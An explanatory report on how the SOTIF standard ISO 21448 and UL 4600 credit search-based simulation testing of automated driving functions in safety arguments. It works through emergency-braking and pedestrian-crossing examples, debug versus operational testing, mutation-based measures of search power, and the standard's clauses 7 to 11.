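# How SOTIF and UL 4600 credit search-based testing evidence in safety arguments

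## What are SOTIF, UL 4600 and search-based testing?

In search-based testing, an algorithm chooses each new test to find failures instead of sampling ordinary use. Developers of driver-assistance and self-driving systems use it mostly in simulation, because the situations that worry them are rare on real roads. SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality", is the subject of ISO 21448, an international standard on vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. UL 4600 is an American standard on how to argue that a self-driving product is safe. Both standards bear on how far manufacturers can rely on a search that has found failures, or has found none, when they claim that a vehicle is safe enough.

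### From a road sign to an injury

A car's automated emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it detects an imminent collision, misclassifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes hard in an empty highway lane. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) uses this case to explain its vocabulary. No sensor has failed, and the software runs as written. An engineer working only from ISO 26262, the older standard on faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, would find no fault to correct.

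The cause is a functional insufficiency, meaning a gap in the specification or a performance limit that can lead to hazardous behaviour without any breakdown. Here it is a performance limit, because the perception software is not accurate enough. Signs can also expose a gap in the specification if the designers left out an uncommon sign, since the system then has no appropriate way to process it. Either kind of insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, meaning a specific condition of the traffic scenario, activates it. ISO does not say what caused the sign to be misclassified, but a low sun behind an overhead gantry just after a bend would be a plausible candidate.

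The misclassification starts as a wrong output from one component and becomes hazardous behaviour when the vehicle as a whole acts on it and brakes. That behaviour creates a hazard, which is a potential source of harm. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists a collision from behind and occupants falling as hazards of unintended braking. A rear-end collision happens only if another car is close behind and its driver does not react in time. ISO treats the following traffic and the lack of control as factors that contribute to the harm, and only the hazard as its source.

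Harm sometimes requires more than one insufficiency. In another of ISO's examples, a driver-assistance system steers and brakes on the highway while the driver is supposed to watch the road. One triggering condition makes the car follow a wrong path, and another prevents the driver-monitoring camera from noticing that the driver is inattentive. Harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver in the same scenario. A test that finds only the wrong path has therefore found hazardous behaviour, but it does not measure how often that behaviour ends in an accident. An engineer also cannot simply multiply the probabilities. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that under ISO 21448 a manufacturer who wants to argue from the rarity of a scenario must account for its statistical dependence on the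 triggering condition. For instance, overhead gantries tend to stand over busy roads, where a car close behind is more likely.

### The four scenario areas

A scenario, in this literature, is a described sequence of traffic scenes. ISO sorts scenarios by whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether anyone has identified them yet, which gives four areas. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list them with the standard's numbering:

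| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The sign scenario is in Area 3 until someone notices the problem. When a test driver reports the false braking, the scenario moves to Area 2. If engineers then improve the classifier and tests confirm that the false braking has stopped, it moves to Area 1. For Area 2, the manufacturer evaluates the risk and reduces it by modifying the function. For Area 3, the manufacturer needs a testing strategy good enough to show that unknown scenarios cause hazardous behaviour rarely enough to be acceptable.

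Reichenbächer and colleagues note that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. Risk also depends on severity and probability. A thousand hazardous scenarios that each occur once in a billion kilometres add up to one event per million kilometres. A single scenario of equal severity that occurs every thousand kilometres poses a thousand times the risk. Finding and fixing many scenarios can therefore leave most of the risk in place if the remaining ones are the common ones.

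Residual risk is the risk left after safety measures are deployed, a definition Betschinske and colleagues take from ISO 26262. Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity. Nobody expects the residual risk to be zero, so the manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion that states what level of risk counts as not unreasonable, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics.

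For known hazardous scenarios this is laborious but tractable, since engineers can stage each one and estimate how often it occurs. Area 3 is harder because nobody can list its scenarios, so nobody can test them one by one or add up their probabilities. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, a literature review from 2023, found that ISO 21448 provides no method or metric for the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability. Reichenbächer and colleagues read ISO 21448 as demanding statistics-based testing for the unknown scenarios, in effect enough representative driving to bound the rate of hazardous behaviour. That is expensive even for driver assistance. Betschinske and colleagues write that the distance becomes infeasible for higher levels of automation if a manufacturer derives it in the same way.

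So there is a strong incentive to search for unknown scenarios instead of waiting to meet them on the road. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of search methods, draws on the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448. It traces an unknown critical scenario either to a factor nobody had thought of or to an unknown combination of familiar ones, such as heavy rain, glare, a slippery road and a car suddenly cutting in. An algorithm can work through combinations of factors that engineers have already named, but it cannot vary a factor that nobody put into the model.

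### How a search works

Suppose that engineers want to know whether their AEB system will ever brake for a sign. A search would run roughly like this:

1. The engineers write a logical scenario, which gives ranges for its parameters instead of fixed values: the car's speed between 80 and 130 km/h, say, along with the height of the sign, the sharpness of the bend, the elevation of the sun and the dirt on the camera lens.
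2. An algorithm picks one value from each range. The result is a concrete scenario, and a simulator runs it with the real driving software in control of the simulated car.
3. A scoring function turns the run into a number for closeness to failure. For false braking, the score could be the gap between the highest collision threat that the software computed during the run and the threshold at which it brakes. A wide gap means an uneventful drive, a narrow one means that the car almost braked, and at zero it brakes.
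4. The algorithm uses the scores so far to choose the next set of values, and the loop returns to step 2 until it finds a failure or the computing budget runs out.

The search depends mostly on the score. Five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 concrete scenarios, and a plain pass or fail result would not distinguish between the safe ones. A graded score can show that the gap narrows as the sun sinks, so the algorithm can concentrate its tests at low sun angles. Evolutionary algorithms do this by altering and recombining the best tests found so far. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores, then tests where the model predicts unsafe behaviour or its predictions are uncertain. If the failure occurs only in a small isolated region and the surrounding scores give no sign of it, these methods help little and may do no better than random sampling.

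Falsification is search-based testing against an explicit safety requirement. The tester states the requirement precisely, for example that the car never brakes hard unless there is an object in its lane within 100 metres, and searches for an input that makes the car violate it. In formal versions, the score is a robustness value that is positive while the requirement holds and negative once the car violates it, and the algorithm tries to lower this value. A single negative value refutes the requirement but does not measure how often the violation would occur in traffic.

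The easiest failure for a search to find may be absurd, such as a pedestrian who leaps three metres sideways into the lane. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely sequence of events that leads to failure. The tester supplies a probability model of the disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of other road users. At each time step an algorithm, often a reinforcement-learning one, selects a disturbance, which has a probability $p(x_t)$ given what came before. Among all sequences $x_1,\dots,x_T$ that end in failure, the algorithm searches for the one with the largest product $p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\cdots p(x_T)$. In practice it receives a reward for reaching a failure and a penalty for every improbable step. The result is one comparatively plausible path to an accident, and its plausibility depends on how accurate the probability model is. The probability of this path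 is not the total probability of failure, which is the sum over all failure paths.

### The standards and their editions

ISO 21448 covers the whole life of a driving function, from specification through hazard analysis and the testing of known and unknown scenarios to monitoring in the field. It applies to functions that depend on complex sensors and processing to understand their surroundings, from emergency braking to full automation. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The first edition, published in June 2022, replaced a preliminary specification from 2019. ISO is working on a second edition, and the German standards institute's project page, DIN's *ISO/AWI 21448*, gives 14 October 2025 as the starting date. ISO opened the study of a working draft on 3 July 2026, but this is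 an early stage, so manufacturers still work from the 2022 text.

The ISO 3450x series covers test scenarios. ISO 34501 (October 2022) defines the vocabulary, and ISO 34502 (November 2022) describes a process for evaluating safety using scenarios, though it applies only to limited-access highways and leaves out misuse. ISO 34503 (2023) is a specification for the operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which a driving system is supposed to work. ISO 34504 (February 2024) describes how to sort scenarios by tags. ISO 34505 (June 2025) is the most relevant of the five to search-based testing. It describes how to evaluate scenarios by criteria including frequency, criticality and complexity, and how to turn them into test cases. It also gives guidance on checking whether a simulation was valid and how often an executed test would occur in reality. Simulators are a weak point in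 any search, since a false braking event is weak evidence if no real camera would see the sign as the simulator draws it. A separate DIN project, *ISO/CD PAS 34506*, began in June 2024 and concerns the qualification of virtual test environments.

UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, prescribes the topics that a manufacturer must address in arguing that an autonomous product is safe. It deliberately sets no pass or fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. The standard first appeared in 2020. In the third edition, published in March 2023, UL (2023) assumes operation without human supervision and adds examples for autonomous trucks. The web store of the American National Standards Institute still listed that edition as the most recent in June 2026.

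### Safety cases and evidence credit

UL 4600 calls for a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. For the braking system, a claim might be that false braking happens no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. ISO makes this comparison in its worked example for AEB, according to Betschinske and colleagues. The evidence might be the records of a test fleet. To connect those records to the claim, the argument would have to show that the fleet drove on the kind of roads where customers will drive, that its instruments would have registered a false braking event, and that nobody has changed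 the software since.

Evidence credit is the weight a test result may be given for a particular claim in a safety argument. The same result can deserve a great deal of credit for one claim and almost none for another. If a search finds that the car brakes for a gantry sign in low sun, that disproves the claim that it never brakes for signs. If engineers repair the classifier and the same tests then pass, the result supports the claim that this triggering condition no longer causes braking, at least in the simulator. It does not show how many false braking events occur per million kilometres, because the algorithm chose tests for their closeness to failure, not their frequency in traffic. Betschinske and colleagues distinguish microscopic risk, the risk in a single scene or scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average risk that a system poses to society. Scenario tests provide evidence about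 microscopic risk, while evaluating residual risk requires quantifying macroscopic risk.

Developers of language models face the same question with automated red-teaming, in which software, often another model, writes and refines inputs until one elicits harmful output. They too cite the results when they argue that a system is safe to release, and they must decide what they can infer from a failure, or from a long search that finds none, about the harm the model will do in actual use.

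## What does a search for failures show, and what does it leave open?

If a simulated car hits a pedestrian it had time to avoid, that one run refutes the claim that the car never does so. This holds even if a search algorithm found the run after thousands of uneventful ones.

Most methods for generating critical tests ignore what the tested vehicle can physically do, as Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. For example, another car may swerve into the lane too close for any brakes to prevent a crash, and the test counts the crash as a failure of the tested car's software. Li and colleagues call this false rejection. An engineer who wants to use a found failure as evidence therefore has to check that the car could have avoided the crash, that the scenario lies within the operational design domain, and that the simulator did not cause the crash.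 A failure that passes these checks shows that a hazard exists, but not how common it is.

### Ten thousand runs at a crossing

Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 50 km/h and a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The test varies the car's distance at that moment from 10 to 110 metres and the pedestrian's speed from 0.5 to 5.5 metres per second. When the pedestrian runs out at 3.5 to 4 metres per second and the car is 25 to 30 metres away, the software misclassifies the runner as a cyclist who will clear the lane in time, and it brakes too late. The car could have stopped, since it needs roughly 20 metres on a dry road.

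Suppose that in real traffic one such encounter in 500 has a distance in that range and one in 200 has a speed in that range. If distance and speed are independent, one encounter in 100,000 falls in the failing region.

One team draws 10,000 runs at random, with each combination as frequent as it is in traffic. It can expect 0.1 failures and has a 90% chance of seeing none. Another team uses 10,000 runs for a search algorithm that tries to minimize the gap between car and pedestrian, and finds 300 failures.

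Three hundred failures in 10,000 runs is 3%, which is 3,000 times the true rate. The 3% reflects where the algorithm directed its runs. If it had stayed in the failing region after its first hit, it would have found thousands of failures, and if the team had stopped it at the first hit, it would have found one. Even without an algorithm, the share depends on choices unrelated to traffic. Runs spread evenly over both ranges would land in the failing region 0.5% of the time, producing about 50 failures. If the engineers had extended the distance range to 210 metres, there would have been 25.

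Reporting 300 bugs would also be wrong, because all 300 failures lie in one small region and a single change to the classification of runners might remove them all. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) argue that the number of faults in a program is not well defined, because different programmers will repair the same failures with different changes. They instead use the term "failure region" for a set of failing inputs that some change to the program fixes exactly. The crossing example has one failure region, which contributes 1 in 100,000 to the car's failure probability whether the search hits it once or 300 times.

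To turn the 300 failures into a failure rate, the team would need to know how often each combination of distance and speed occurs in traffic. With that and a record of how the algorithm chose its runs, the team could, under some conditions, reweight the results to estimate the probability of failure.

### Finding faults and measuring reliability

Frankl and colleagues distinguish debug testing from operational testing. In debug testing, the tester picks inputs that seem likely to make the program fail. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs with the frequencies expected in real use and waits for failures. A search algorithm does debug testing, while a test fleet on ordinary roads does operational testing, at least if it drives where customers will drive.

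Earlier comparisons had mostly asked which method was more likely to find a failure. Frankl and colleagues asked which one leaves the better program behind, and measured this by delivered reliability: how likely the program is to fail in use after the tester has fixed everything that testing found. Each failure region $i$ has two probabilities in their model. The failure rate $q_i$ is the probability that an input from real use lands in the region, and the detection rate $d_i$ is the probability that a debug test does. The tester notices every failure and repairs the whole region. After $T$ debug tests, a region has escaped with probability $(1-d_i)^T$, so the expected failure probability of the finished program is

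$$E_{\text{debug}}=\sum_i q_i(1-d_i)^T, \qquad E_{\text{operational}}=\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^T.$$

In the second formula the detection rate is simply the failure rate, because the tests imitate use.

If the runners are the car's only problem, the search wins easily, with a detection rate of about 0.03 against a failure rate of 0.00001. (The formula assumes independent tests, and an algorithm that learns from earlier runs violates that by design, so this is only a rough guide.) Now suppose that the car has another weakness. It stops in good time for very slow pedestrians, but once in 1,000 encounters it then takes the almost motionless figure for a bollard and drives on. In neighbouring runs the car waits at a comfortable distance, so the scores give no warning, and none of the algorithm's 10,000 runs lands there. The expected failures per million encounters are then:

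| | Before testing | After random runs and repairs | After the search and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runners | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Very slow pedestrians | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,010 | about 9 | 1,000 |

The search found 300 failures, but repairing them removed 1% of the failure probability. The random runs would find only about ten failures, nearly all involving very slow pedestrians, and repairing that one weakness would remove 99%.

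Frankl and colleagues call the extreme form of this the debugger's nightmare, in which testers keep finding and fixing failures that hardly ever occur in use. There is some evidence that software contains many such failures. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) cite a study of large IBM systems in which E. Adams found that over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao and colleagues apply the 1998 model to vehicles and conclude that neither scenario-based testing nor accumulated mileage is always better.

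In the model, searching for failures can also produce the better program. In one of Frankl and colleagues' examples, a program has one large failure region, with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and 19 small ones at 1 in 10,000 each. Debug testing is good at finding the large region but rarely finds the others. After 400 tests, operational testing is more likely to have found a failure (69% against 64%), but debug testing produces a slightly more reliable program because it tends to find the large region, and fixing that region reduces the failure rate most. After about 1,300 tests, the two programs are equally reliable. After 10,000, the operationally tested program fails less than half as often.

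A search for faults improves reliability if it is good at finding the failure regions that come up often in real use. With a single failure region, it only needs a detection rate above the failure rate, or more than ten times the failure rate if each of its tests costs ten times as much as a random test. With several regions, a tester who is good at guessing where failures lie can still do worse than random testing. Frankl and colleagues computed a case with one region at a failure rate of 1% and five at 0.1%, where the target was to bring the total down from 1.5% to 1%. The tester searching for failures had a 50% chance of hitting each small region with a single test, 500 times its failure rate. In six tests, this tester found at least one failure 97% of the time but reached the target only 4% of the time, while six random tests reached it 6% of the time. Frankl and colleagues admit that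 the numbers are contrived, and they also treat every repair as perfect. However, *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, which takes into account that programs start out with different faults, finds the arguments for operational testing stronger than earlier studies had.

Some researchers try to combine the two aims. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) proposes a search for errors in neural networks that weighs both how likely an input is to occur in use and how close it is to causing an error. This approach resembles adaptive stress testing. For language models, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes the same distinction as Frankl and colleagues and places benchmarks of deliberately hard tasks closer to debug testing.

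### When the search finds nothing

No test short of trying every input can prove that a program has no faults, as Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, note. How much trust an uneventful test earns depends on how likely the test was to expose a fault if there was one. For a search, call this probability its power, $w$. If engineers believed beforehand with probability $p$ that a failure region exists, then after an empty search they should believe it with probability

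$$\frac{p(1-w)}{p(1-w)+(1-p)}.$$

If engineers initially think there is a 50% chance that a failure exists, a search with 90% power that finds none lowers that probability to 9%. An empty search with 10% power lowers it only to 47%, so the engineers learn almost nothing.

A search's power also depends on the kind of failure. The search at the crossing is almost certain to find the runners and has no chance of finding the slow pedestrians. If it finds no failures after a repair, that is good evidence about runners but none about anyone else. By contrast, if 10,000 random runs from real traffic pass without a failure, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, whatever the causes (manufacturers derive test distances by similar reasoning). That bound would rule out the slow-pedestrian weakness, but it is 30 times too loose to rule out the one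 involving runners.

### Planting faults to measure power

Engineers can estimate how well a search finds faults by planting known ones and counting how many it detects. In mutation testing, they make many copies of the software, each with one small change such as a reversed comparison, and run the same tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of altered copies that the tests detect.

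In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022) planted 141,278 faults in seven programs and measured how many of them four popular fuzzers detected. Fuzzers are programs that feed software malformed inputs until it crashes. They are closely related to the search algorithms in this report because most use feedback from earlier runs to choose the next input. The best fuzzer, AFL++, executed the altered code for 30.9% of the faults and detected 28.3% of those, which is 8.8% of all planted faults. With a more sensitive tool for detecting memory errors, the figure rose to 9.1%.

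Most of the time the fuzzer never reached the planted fault, and when it did, it usually failed to detect the misbehaviour. Some of the planted changes don't affect what the program does, so no test could detect them. Görz and colleagues cite estimates that these make up 10 to 23% of the total. Even if 23% is excluded, AFL++ found only about one in nine of the remaining faults. A run of this fuzzer that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the program has no faults of the planted kinds.

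Coverage, the share of the software or scenario space that the tests exercised, is a poor measure of their power to find faults, though it is often used as one. In *Mutation Testing of Simulink Cyber-Physical System Models*, Kavak, Kilincceker and colleagues (2026) planted 459 faults in three control models from a manufacturer of ventilation systems, and the manufacturer's own tests found 250. For one model, the tests exercised every decision and condition in the logic but missed 16 of 89 faults. For another, the best of 21 tests found 40.1% of the faults alone, and all 21 together found 41.0%. The manufacturer could not have seen from the coverage figures that the other 20 tests added so little.

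In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) planted 20 faults in a simple simulated car and compared random tests with tests chosen to cover as many different situations as possible. The car was so immature that about a third of runs had an accident even with no planted fault, so they could use only the seven faults that were easiest to trigger. Both methods found all seven, but this does not show that they are equally powerful, because even a weak search may find faults that are easy to trigger.

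In falsification, a fault should count as found only if a test violates the stated requirement on a copy of the system altered to contain the fault and satisfies it on the original. Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2023) use this definition in *Property-Based Mutation Testing*. They tested a model of an automatic transmission that had to keep engine and vehicle speed below set limits. Several tests changed the outputs of an altered copy without pushing either speed over its limit. Ordinary mutation testing would count the fault as found, although a tester checking the limits would have seen nothing wrong.

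For SOTIF, the planted defects should resemble functional insufficiencies rather than programming mistakes. Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, proposes altering the messages between parts of the driving software, for example by deleting a detected obstacle for one second before the planning software receives it. This imitates a perception system that briefly loses sight of a pedestrian. The proposal has not yet produced a measurement of a search's power to detect defects. Shin also notes that mutation testing assumes that tests which catch simple planted faults will catch complicated real ones. Researchers have confirmed this for ordinary software, but not yet for driving systems.

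### After a fix

If the engineers repair the runner problem and the 300 failing runs all pass when repeated, this is weak evidence, because they designed the repair after seeing those runs.

The repair may fix only part of the failing region. An algorithm that keeps searching near its first failure might have found nearly all of its 300 failures at speeds between 3.5 and 3.7 metres per second. If the engineers retrain the classifier on these, it may learn to recognise runners up to 3.7 and keep misreading them from there to 4. All 300 runs would then pass, but about three fifths of the region would remain, or 6 failures per million encounters. Frankl and colleagues note that a programmer who knows which part of the input space a failure came from may repair only that part. Their model excludes partial repairs and repairs that cause new failures, so its figures are best cases. Fresh runs in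 and around the failing region, which the engineers did not see while working on the repair, would be better evidence.

Running the whole search again after fixing what it found helps less than one would expect, because the remaining weaknesses are mostly those it is bad at finding. If there are 100 possible weaknesses, and the search has a 90% chance of finding each of 50 easy ones and a 1% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones, the first run finds about 45. Once engineers fix those, about 5 easy ones and 50 hard ones are left. The same search now finds about 5 of the remaining 55, so its power has fallen from about 45% to 9%. Görz and colleagues note a similar effect in benchmarks built from the faults of released programs. If the developers used a certain fuzzer before release, the faults it finds best are already gone, and it will look worse than it is.

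In practice, a re-run after a patch can be even weaker evidence, because a search that starts from the same points and uses the same score may repeat its old path. The patch can also widen the gaps around the old failures, so that the score no longer steers the search toward the part of the failure region that survived. A re-run that finds nothing is still useful for checking that the repair did not break something else nearby, but to look for what the first search missed, engineers should change the score, the algorithm or the parameters.

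### How much credit does an empty search deserve?

The case for search is strongest for rare failures. Suppose that engineers plant 100 weaknesses at the crossing, each as rare in traffic as the runners, and a search of 10,000 runs finds 95 of them. If one more weakness of this kind exists, the search would miss it only 5% of the time, while 10,000 random runs would miss it 90% of the time. Matching the search would take about 300,000 random runs. Frankl and colleagues accept that when failures in use are extremely rare, operational testing has almost no chance of finding them, and only debug testing offers some hope of improvement. In their model, a debug campaign that finds no failures is at least as informative as an equally long operational one that finds none if $d_i \ge q_i$ for every region that might exist. They call this a very strong assumption, and suspect that testers' faith in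 debug testing usually rests on it. Engineers can guarantee a weaker version of it by drawing, say, a tenth of the runs at random from traffic, so that the campaign is never worse than a random one a tenth as long.

The main argument against planting weaknesses is that engineers can only plant the ones they have thought of. The search cannot find Area 3 scenarios that depend on a factor missing from the model, and planting more weaknesses will not reveal this limitation.

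Another objection is that people who credit a search that found no failures in hard cases usually assume that a car which copes with hard cases also copes with easier ones. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots and found that this assumption was false for most of them. A car with such an autopilot might stop for a pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead but hit one who steps out 40 metres ahead. Commercial autopilots may be more consistent, but a manufacturer would have to show that before relying on the assumption.

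Incentives are also a problem. A failure is informative even if a crude search found it, but how much an empty result shows depends on how good the search was, and the easiest way to get one is to search badly. If the manufacturer both chooses the search and benefits when it finds nothing, others have little reason to trust an empty result without a measurement of how reliably the search finds faults, preferably faults that someone else planted.

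That measurement addresses the incentive problem fairly well. It would also address inconsistent autopilots if some of the planted weaknesses were in easy scenarios. It cannot help with factors missing from the model. I think a powerful search that finds no failures therefore supports only the claim that weaknesses of the planted kinds are unlikely to remain in this logical scenario, as the simulator represents it. A claim that the car fails less than once in a given number of kilometres needs evidence about traffic, which the search did not collect.

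## How does ISO 21448 use search results?

Suppose a search on the emergency braking system finds a failure. The simulated car comes out of a bend at 115 km/h with the sun 5 degrees above the horizon and some dirt on the camera lens, misclassifies an overhead sign as a vehicle and brakes hard in an empty lane. Nobody at the manufacturer had seen this before, so the scenario was in Area 3 (unknown and hazardous). Clauses 7 to 13 of ISO 21448 cover what the manufacturer does next, from first analysing the failure to monitoring cars on the road.

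ISO publishes the definitions and table of contents of ISO 21448 for free and sells the rest. Public information about its requirements therefore comes mostly from researchers who cite and paraphrase them, especially Betschinske and colleagues.

### Which failures count

The manufacturer has listed the vehicle's possible hazardous behaviours under clause 6. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it can remove a behaviour from this list only if every hazard the behaviour could cause is either generally controllable or harmless. A rear-end collision after unintended braking is neither. Unintended braking was therefore on the list before the search began, and the search has found a new cause of it.

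ISO 26262 grades hazards by severity, controllability and exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters. ISO 21448 requires no such grading. Putze (2023) points out in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that severity and controllability become yes-or-no questions, exposure drops out, and ISO gives no general reason why this simplification should be enough. The simplification is useful for search results because engineers cannot use a failure's rarity to dismiss it at this stage, which would otherwise be an easy way to discard most of what a search finds. Rarity matters later, when they compare the risk with the acceptance criterion.

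A failure outside the operational design domain can also count. In ISO's example, a driver activates a highway function in a city and the car fails to react to a stop sign. ISO treats this as direct misuse, which is a potential triggering condition, even if the car has a positioning system meant to prevent this use.

ISO 21448 excludes attacks and deliberate abuse, even when a search finds them. ISO covers attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities in a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The draft released for comment, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives an example of abuse in which a fake hand makes the car detect hands on the steering wheel.

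Because of this exclusion, a result from an adversarial search counts under ISO 21448 only if the same input could occur without an adversary. For example, an algorithm may find a pattern of pixels that makes the classifier label a blank sign as a lorry. If the pattern could come only from someone tampering with the sign or the camera, the finding is a matter for the security engineers. If dirt, rain or sensor noise could produce it, the finding falls under ISO 21448, because the standard lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes of hazardous behaviour.

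### Clause 7: from a failing run to a triggering condition

Clause 7 covers functional insufficiencies and the conditions that activate them. Engineers analyse the planning algorithms, the sensors, the actuators and foreseeable misuse, and list what could go wrong. ISO calls a listed condition a "potential" triggering condition until someone has shown that it can initiate a hazardous reaction, and it makes the same distinction for insufficiencies. If the simulation is valid, one failing run shows without any statistics that the gantry sign can initiate such a reaction.

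However, a failing run is a set of parameter values, some of which may be unrelated to the failure. The engineers would repeat the run, changing one value at a time. If the car still brakes when the lens is clean, but not when the sun is at 20 degrees or the road is straight, the triggering condition is a low sun that appears behind a sign just after a bend. Engineers who record only the original values risk fixing the failure for just that combination of values.

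Engineers also have to locate the insufficiency. A search run on the camera software alone finds what ISO calls an output insufficiency, a wrong output from one element, and the rest of the car may compensate for it. If a car brakes only when its camera and radar both detect a vehicle, a camera that misreads an overhead sign as a vehicle has no effect unless the radar also detects the sign's steel gantry as one. This would be a multiple-point functional insufficiency, in which the elements cause hazardous behaviour only in combination. To show hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level, the engineers have to run the whole system.

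Clause 7 ends by requiring the manufacturer to show that the function can be made acceptably safe in scenarios that contain the triggering condition. If it already is, work continues with the test strategy in clause 9. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the function.

### Clause 8: changing the function

The measures ISO lists under clause 8 include modifying the system, restricting the function and handing authority back to the driver. For the gantry, the engineers could retrain the classifier or stop the car from braking at full force on camera evidence alone when the sun is low. That restriction would also weaken the braking for a real lorry in low sun, so it might create a new hazard.

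As Betschinske and colleagues describe it, every modification goes back into the specification, and the process restarts from there. The earlier search results then describe the previous version of the software. Repeating 10,000 simulated runs takes much less time than repeating months of driving, so search is convenient at this stage, although a repeat mostly checks the repair.

### Clause 9: deciding what the tests must show

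Under clause 9, the manufacturer chooses its test methods and translates each acceptance criterion into validation targets. ISO's example targets are an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour, and one hazardous behaviour of a certain severity in a set number of parking manoeuvres. The manufacturer must justify these methods, and Betschinske and colleagues cite a requirement that they sufficiently cover the relevant scenario space, including unknown scenarios.

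Whether a search can show that a criterion holds or fails depends on the kind of criterion. In one ISO 21448 example, a lane-keeping assistant intervenes when it should not, and the manufacturer may compare the resulting sideways movement with that caused by a gust of wind, which drivers can control. A search suits this criterion well because it sets a limit on behaviour. The algorithm looks for the strongest unwanted intervention, and a single intervention that exceeds the limit shows that the car violates the criterion.

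Most acceptance criteria require an estimate of how much harm the system causes, which a search does not supply. ISO 21448 permits qualitative criteria but names only quantitative ones, as Putze notes. GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as good as comparable existing ones. A positive risk balance requires it to prevent more harm than it causes. ALARP requires reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and minimum endogenous mortality compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

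### Clause 10: the scenario is now known

The gantry scenario moved from Area 3 to Area 2 when the engineers understood the failure and recorded it. Clause 10 covers tests of known scenarios, first on sensing, planning and actuation, then on the integrated vehicle. For the gantry, the main test is whether the repaired camera software recognises signs in low sun, in both real and simulated images. If the integrated vehicle then passes, the scenario moves to Area 1.

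If the repair is imperfect, the scenario stays in Area 2 and the manufacturer has to estimate the remaining risk. Putze writes the probability of a given harm $H$ as a sum over triggering conditions $T$, hazardous behaviours $B$ and the circumstances $E$ in which the behaviour can hurt someone:

$$P(H)=\sum_{E,B,T}P(T)\,P(B\mid T)\,P(E\mid B,T)\,P(H\mid E,B,T).$$

Simulation can provide $P(B\mid T)$, the probability that the car brakes falsely given a low sun behind a gantry. To estimate it, the engineers must sample runs as such situations occur in traffic and leave out the search's hit rate. If the estimate is 1 in 10,000 and cars meet this situation once every 1,000 km, this false braking happens about once in 10 million kilometres. In Putze's comparison of sources, neither simulation nor proving grounds nor traffic data supply $P(T)$, the frequency of the situation, presumably because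 ordinary traffic records do not note where the sun stood relative to a sign, so someone has to collect that data separately.

It is also debatable whether the scenario was ever unknown. In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) observe that "known scenario" has no objective definition, since a manufacturer and a testing body may each have its own database. In a search, the engineers write the logical scenario, so it is known from the start, but the concrete scenario that fails may be new. As in the pedestrian crossing example, hundreds of failing runs may amount to one discovery, so a manufacturer should not report them as hundreds of scenarios moved out of Area 3.

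### Clause 11: the scenarios nobody has found

Finding the gantry failure does not show how many other failures remain. Clause 11 requires the manufacturer to show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criterion. Birkemeyer and colleagues quote the standard's requirement that the likelihood of encountering an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour be "sufficiently small". According to ISO's list of contents, the manufacturer must produce validation results for unknown hazardous scenarios and an evaluation of the residual risk. Search logs could be included in the validation results, since they show what the engineers looked for and found, but the evaluation of residual risk needs evidence about frequency.

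Birkemeyer and colleagues count 16 methods for evaluating residual risk in the standard's Table 11. For clause 11, Betschinske and colleagues name long-term fleet testing and real-world scenario exploration. Fleet testing is operational testing. Exploration, as the name suggests, is closer to search, because the testers look for unfamiliar situations. Injecting potential triggering conditions, which ISO mentions in its introduction, is closer still, since the tester decides what the camera sees. Tests of edge cases and worst cases also resemble search, as do tests with randomised inputs, unless the testers draw those inputs with the frequencies found in traffic.

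ISO 26262 specifies how strongly it recommends a method at each integrity level. ISO 21448 does not require integrity levels, so a manufacturer has to defend its mix of methods on their merits. A mix consisting only of search would be hard to defend, because it could show that the manufacturer looked hard for unknown scenarios but not that any that remain are rare.

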